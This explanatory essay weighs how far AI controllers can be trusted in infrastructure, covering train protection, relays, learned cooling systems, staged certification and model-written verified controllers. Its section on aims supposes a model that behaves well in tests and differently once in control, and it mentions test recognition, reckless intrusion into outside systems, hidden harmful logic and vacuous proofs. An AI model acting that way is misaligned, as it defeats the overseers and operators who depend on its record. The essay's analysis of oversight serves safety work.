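Lille opened a metro without drivers in 1983, and by 2018 the transport association UITP counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities. A driverless train usually relies on two separate systems. One does the driving, deciding when to accelerate and where to stop. The other, automatic train protection, makes sure the train can always stop within the stretch of track reserved for it. In simplified form, it applies the emergency brakes as soon as this stops being true:

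speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) ≤ distance to the end of the reserved track

At 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 291 metres to stop. Engineers can check this stopping distance for every point on the line. As long as the protection system works, the driving software can be mediocre or even faulty without causing a collision between trains.

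Fences, tunnels and platform doors make trains easier to automate by keeping people off the track, so the control system rarely has to detect pedestrians. A train can also usually stop safely, so its brakes come on if it loses contact with the control system. Stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel is not safe, however, which is one reason staff still watch from a control room.

A protective relay has an even narrower job. A basic overcurrent relay opens a circuit breaker when the current has been too high for too long, and one standard curve sets the delay in seconds:

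delay = M × 0.14 ÷ ((I ÷ S)^0.02 − 1)

I is the current, S is the level at which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier the engineer chooses. If M is 0.1, a current of twice S opens the breaker after about 1 second, and a current of ten times S does so after about 0.3 seconds. A technician can feed in a test current and compare the delay with the one the formula gives.

Relays earned trust despite making mistakes. In its reliability reports from the late 2010s, NERC classed roughly 7 to 9 percent of protection system operations as mistaken, and most of those were unnecessary disconnections. In August 2003, a relay in Ohio disconnected an overloaded line as if it had a short circuit, which helped spread a blackout affecting about 50 million people. Engineers still rely on relays because they can usually reconstruct such a mistake and correct the setting. Operators also cannot replace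 relays, because equipment can burn out before a person notices the fault.

### A learned controller for cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind gave data-centre operators a system that recommended cooling settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system began to apply the settings itself two years later. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the most efficient settings that stay within its limits and sends them to the data centre.

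The operators had asked for the change because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Saving effort is a good reason to automate, but it doesn't show that automation is safe. Google relied on separate safeguards for that. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks them again. Operators can switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules. Google also limited the AI's operating range, accepting smaller savings.

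Energy efficiency was 12 percent better than the historical level when direct control began, and about 30 percent better nine months later. Because the comparison is with the past, part of that gain could come from weather or other changes. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local check rejected an action or how often operators took over, figures that would be more informative about safety.

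Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a fairer test at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. One of their methods alternated daily between the AI and the usual rule-based controller, so that both ran in similar weather. Under AI control, the cooling systems used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

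Every five minutes, their system considers 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predict what each combination would do, and the system keeps a combination only if:

average prediction + α × disagreement between the networks ≤ limit

A higher α makes the system more cautious. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 8°C, and the networks predict 7.4°C on average with a disagreement of 0.4°C. With α at 1, the total is 7.8°C and the settings pass. With α at 2, it is 8.2°C and they fail. If all the networks make the same mistake, however, they will agree and the filter will let a bad action through. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee limits on the settings, but not on future temperatures, which stay within limits only if the predictions are right. The building's own control system therefore also checks each action and can change it.

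The team retrained the networks every day, so 300 good days would be the record of 300 slightly different controllers. That would be a serious objection in air traffic control, but it matters less here because a building warms up slowly and the old controller is always available.

There is little public evidence about how these systems perform over the long term. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the tests in the two buildings as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) does, and Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, call their core algorithm similar to the data-centre one. The label makes little difference to the question of trust, because in both the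 building tests and the data-centre system, learned networks chose the settings and fixed checks limited them.

Operators can reasonably trust a learned controller with a slow process that has clear limits and a working fallback. Robotaxis are evidence that learned controllers can also be trusted with fast decisions, but Waymo needed hundreds of millions of miles of driving to gather that evidence.

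### Three positions on language models

Cummings, who wants a moratorium until developers can predict hallucinations, accepts much of this. Cummings divides reasoning into skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. For a drone, keeping level is a skill, and staying inside a permitted area means following a rule. Knowledge is needed when no rule fits, and expertise when almost everything is uncertain. Cummings considers conventional automation and older kinds of machine learning highly reliable at skills and rules. But developers want to use language models for judgement under uncertainty.

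The best reason to wait before trusting AI with infrastructure is that judgement matters most in emergencies nobody has rehearsed, where a model's past record is least informative. Cummings gives the example of an American MQ-9 drone lost in 2023 after a Russian jet dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself. Time delays also prevented its remote supervisors from stepping in, so the example counts against relying on distant supervisors too.

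Some people would accept a language model in infrastructure control only with a separate safeguard that blocks dangerous commands. They argue that requiring developers to predict hallucinations may be the wrong requirement, because nobody can predict a human controller's next mistake either, and air traffic control deals with this by limiting the harm one mistake can do. A city can thoroughly test a safeguard such as a conflict monitor without understanding the model whose commands it checks. The argument is weakest where the danger is hard to write as a rule, such as an unreasonable delay to an ambulance.

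Others would extend a model's authority in stages as evidence accumulates. Al-Refai and colleagues propose graded certification for AI agents, modelled on existing systems in aviation and carmaking. They also show that it is still far off. Across power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, they found no standard tests of trustworthiness, little use of formal verification or monitoring during operation, and inadequate human oversight. The best argument for stages is that a ban produces no operating evidence, so it could outlast the problem that justified it. The danger is that managers will extend the model's authority after months of ordinary weather, before it has faced a bad storm.

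For many uses, guards should be combined with staged introduction, because the guard limits harm while engineers gather evidence. Neither is enough in the last minute before two aircraft would collide. Nobody has written a guard that could judge every instruction in that minute, and a supervisor has no time to intervene. On present evidence, Cummings's answer is right for such decisions.

### What a staged path would look like

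Human air traffic controllers already train in stages. They start in a classroom and a simulator, then handle live traffic beside an instructor who can take over. Once qualified, they may work only in the airspace they have trained for.

Suppose a city with 1,000 signals wants a language model to write its timing plans. It divides the signals into 50 districts, each needing four new plans a day, or 200 plans in total. The signal controllers still enforce minimum greens and pedestrian times, and the conflict monitors stay in place. The city might set these conditions:

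| Stage | What the model does | Test for moving up | Trigger for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Writes plans that nobody uses | A full year, including snow and deliberately broken detectors, without a dangerous plan | A dangerous plan restarts the trial |
| Advice | Shows its plan after an engineer has drafted one | Reviewers who don't know who wrote each plan find the model's at least as safe | An engineer adopts a dangerous plan |
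| Approval | Loads a plan after an engineer approves it | 30,000 plans without a dangerous one | A dangerous plan, or engineers missing too many planted errors |
| Limited autonomy | Loads its own plans in five quiet districts | A year with no more near-misses than in similar districts | A dangerous plan gets past the controllers' limits, or the limits block too many plans |
| Wider autonomy | Takes on the other 45 districts, 15 at a time | The same test in each new group | The same triggers |

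Any change of model, at any stage, sends the city back to a shadow trial.

The approval stage would take five months, long enough for engineers to check 30,000 plans at 200 a day. If none were dangerous, the rule of three would show that the model writes fewer than 1 dangerous plan in 10,000. A dangerous plan has to count even if an engineer corrected it, because nobody will correct plans at the next stage. At five minutes per plan, the checks take nearly 17 hours of work a day, so the city needs two or three engineers for this alone. Even a model that passes could write up to seven dangerous plans a year once it runs every district, and the controllers' limits would have to stop those.

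The pass marks here are only examples. A city should set its own before the trial begins, because the pressure to give the AI direct control grows whether or not the model is safe. Google's operators wanted their AI to have direct control because acting on its advice was too much work, and a city's engineers will probably feel the same after approving thousands of plans.

Average scores are also a poor basis for promoting an AI system to more control. In the NATS exam that Carvell and colleagues gave their two agents, a single perceived safety error often lowers the grade severely, and good planning does not make up for it. Hawk failed its second attempt on safety alone, but a city that added up points for delay, fuel and safety might have promoted it.

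The whole path takes nearly five and a half years, plus however long the advice stage lasts. Few AI companies keep a model available unchanged for that long. The city would therefore need a version it can store and run itself, and would have to ignore newer models that score better on general tests. It would also need to keep enough engineers to take the work back, because without them it could not do what the last column of the table describes.

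### Controllers that AI writes in advance

A language model can also help without taking part in live decisions. Engineers write a precise specification of what a signal controller must do. The model writes the controller's program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. A conventional program called a proof checker then verifies every step of the proof. The city installs the controller, which runs as fixed logic. The model could take three weeks and fail 500 times without affecting traffic, because its work is finished before the controller is installed.

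Engineers were proving software correct before language models existed. The developers of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, used a formal method called B to prove its safety software correct. The software had about 86,000 lines of code and needed nearly 28,000 proofs. The developers reported that later testing found no errors in the proved code. Few other projects could afford to pay experts for so much work.

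Language models can now write some programs and prove that they meet a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether models could do this. Ordinary commercial models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs. They succeeded on 44 percent in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and 27 percent in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best results had risen from 68 to 96 percent in about a year. Models have improved since the study, but most of its tasks were much smaller than a metro's safety software.

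A model with a 27 percent success rate is useful here because the checker rejects its failures before anyone installs them. That rate would be far too low for a model that controlled live signals.

A proof that a controller meets its specification covers every input and sequence of events that the proof's assumptions allow, including combinations that would take centuries to turn up in testing, so it avoids the main problem with demonstrating very low failure rates. But it does not show that the specification is right. A controller that keeps every light red permanently satisfies the rule "never show green to crossing traffic". If engineers add a rule that every waiting car must get a green within two minutes, the controller might still give pedestrians only three seconds to cross.

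The proof also doesn't cover sensors and wiring unless someone describes how they can fail. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the signal to change direction from reaching the motors, so they stayed in their previous setting. Software that correctly sent the signal would not have prevented the accident.

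The model may also satisfy the checker in a useless way. If it assumes something that can never be true, such as a queue being both longer and shorter than five cars, almost anything follows logically. People should therefore write or approve the specification and the assumptions, and the model should not be able to edit them.

This approach suits traffic signals, relays and railway signalling, where people can state the main dangers precisely. It suits tactical air traffic control less well, because a proof needs a precise definition of safe control, and Carvell and colleagues are still trying to turn instructors' judgements about "ensuring" separation into numbers. It partly suits power grids. A model could prepare switching sequences for thousands of possible failures, and a conventional solver could check each one, but operators would still face combinations of failures that nobody had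 prepared for.

### Aims as well as reliability

A failure rate measured in tests is useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Unlike a relay, a capable language model may be able to tell a test from a real fault, and it might pursue something other than what its operators want.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will behave well until it controls a whole region's grid and then act differently. Such a model would produce the same record in a shadow trial as a trustworthy one, so the chance would still be 1 in 1,000 after a perfect year. Longer testing helps a lot with ordinary faults, but it would not reduce this risk.

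Nobody has shown that a model used for signal timing or switching would behave like this. Anthropic found recklessness rather than concealment when its models broke into outside systems. But even reckless behaviour can be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search of about 141,000 records found three incidents and missed a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

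The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that their developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from the models of July 2026 was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them trustworthy. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

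The reassurance from AI's limited capability may not last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models grow and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It still considered the catastrophic risk from them low. Neither document is about power grids, but grid operators would use models from the same companies.

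A model that understands the grid better will probably make fewer ordinary mistakes, but its operator can be less sure that it is incapable of doing serious harm on purpose. The sensible choice is usually the least capable model that can do the job. A small model that picks signal phases and cannot run other software or reach the internet is much less worrying than a general-purpose agent with the same task.

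Writing controllers in advance also reduces this risk. If a controller has a valid proof and the proof's assumptions hold, it cannot break the rule that the proof covers, whatever the aims of the model that wrote it. The model could still hide something harmful in the parts of the controller that nobody specified, so engineers would have to keep those parts small and read them.

### The cost of refusing

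Refusing automation also has drawbacks. Some events, such as short circuits, happen too fast for people to respond and do damage while an operator is still reading the alarm.

Staff shortages make the choice harder. Suppose a storm causes 40 faults on a rural network at night, and the only dispatcher on duty needs ten minutes for each. The last customers wait almost seven hours. If an AI could restore the 30 simplest cases, the dispatcher would finish the other ten in an hour and 40 minutes. For someone who depends on an electric breathing machine, the five hours saved could matter more than a small chance of an AI error. But an AI that switched on a line under repair could kill the crew. Crews already protect themselves with padlocked switches and earthing cables, and a utility should not relax those protections even if the software seems reliable.

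The AI should be compared with conventional software as well as with a dispatcher facing a long queue. Many utilities already have software that locates a fault, isolates it and reconnects customers on either side. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that such systems had reduced the number of customers affected by an outage by up to 45 percent. A utility that installs this software instead of a language model would lose only the model's additional abilities, such as reading crews' written notes or handling a combination of faults that nobody programmed for. Cities also have a conventional alternative, the signal-control algorithm MaxPressure, which delivers most of the improvement that language models have shown over fixed signal timing.

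The most understaffed places also have the fewest people to run a shadow trial, check plans or take over when the model fails. A small utility could use a model version and a guard that a larger one had already tested, though it would still have to test them on its own network. It might do better to hire a second dispatcher, but that could be harder to justify in the budget if an AI seems to work well enough.

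Some utilities probably already use the conventional software and have tried to hire without success. If their customers still wait hours after every storm, they have a reasonable case for letting a model handle the simplest faults at night, within fixed limits, before they have all the evidence they would like.
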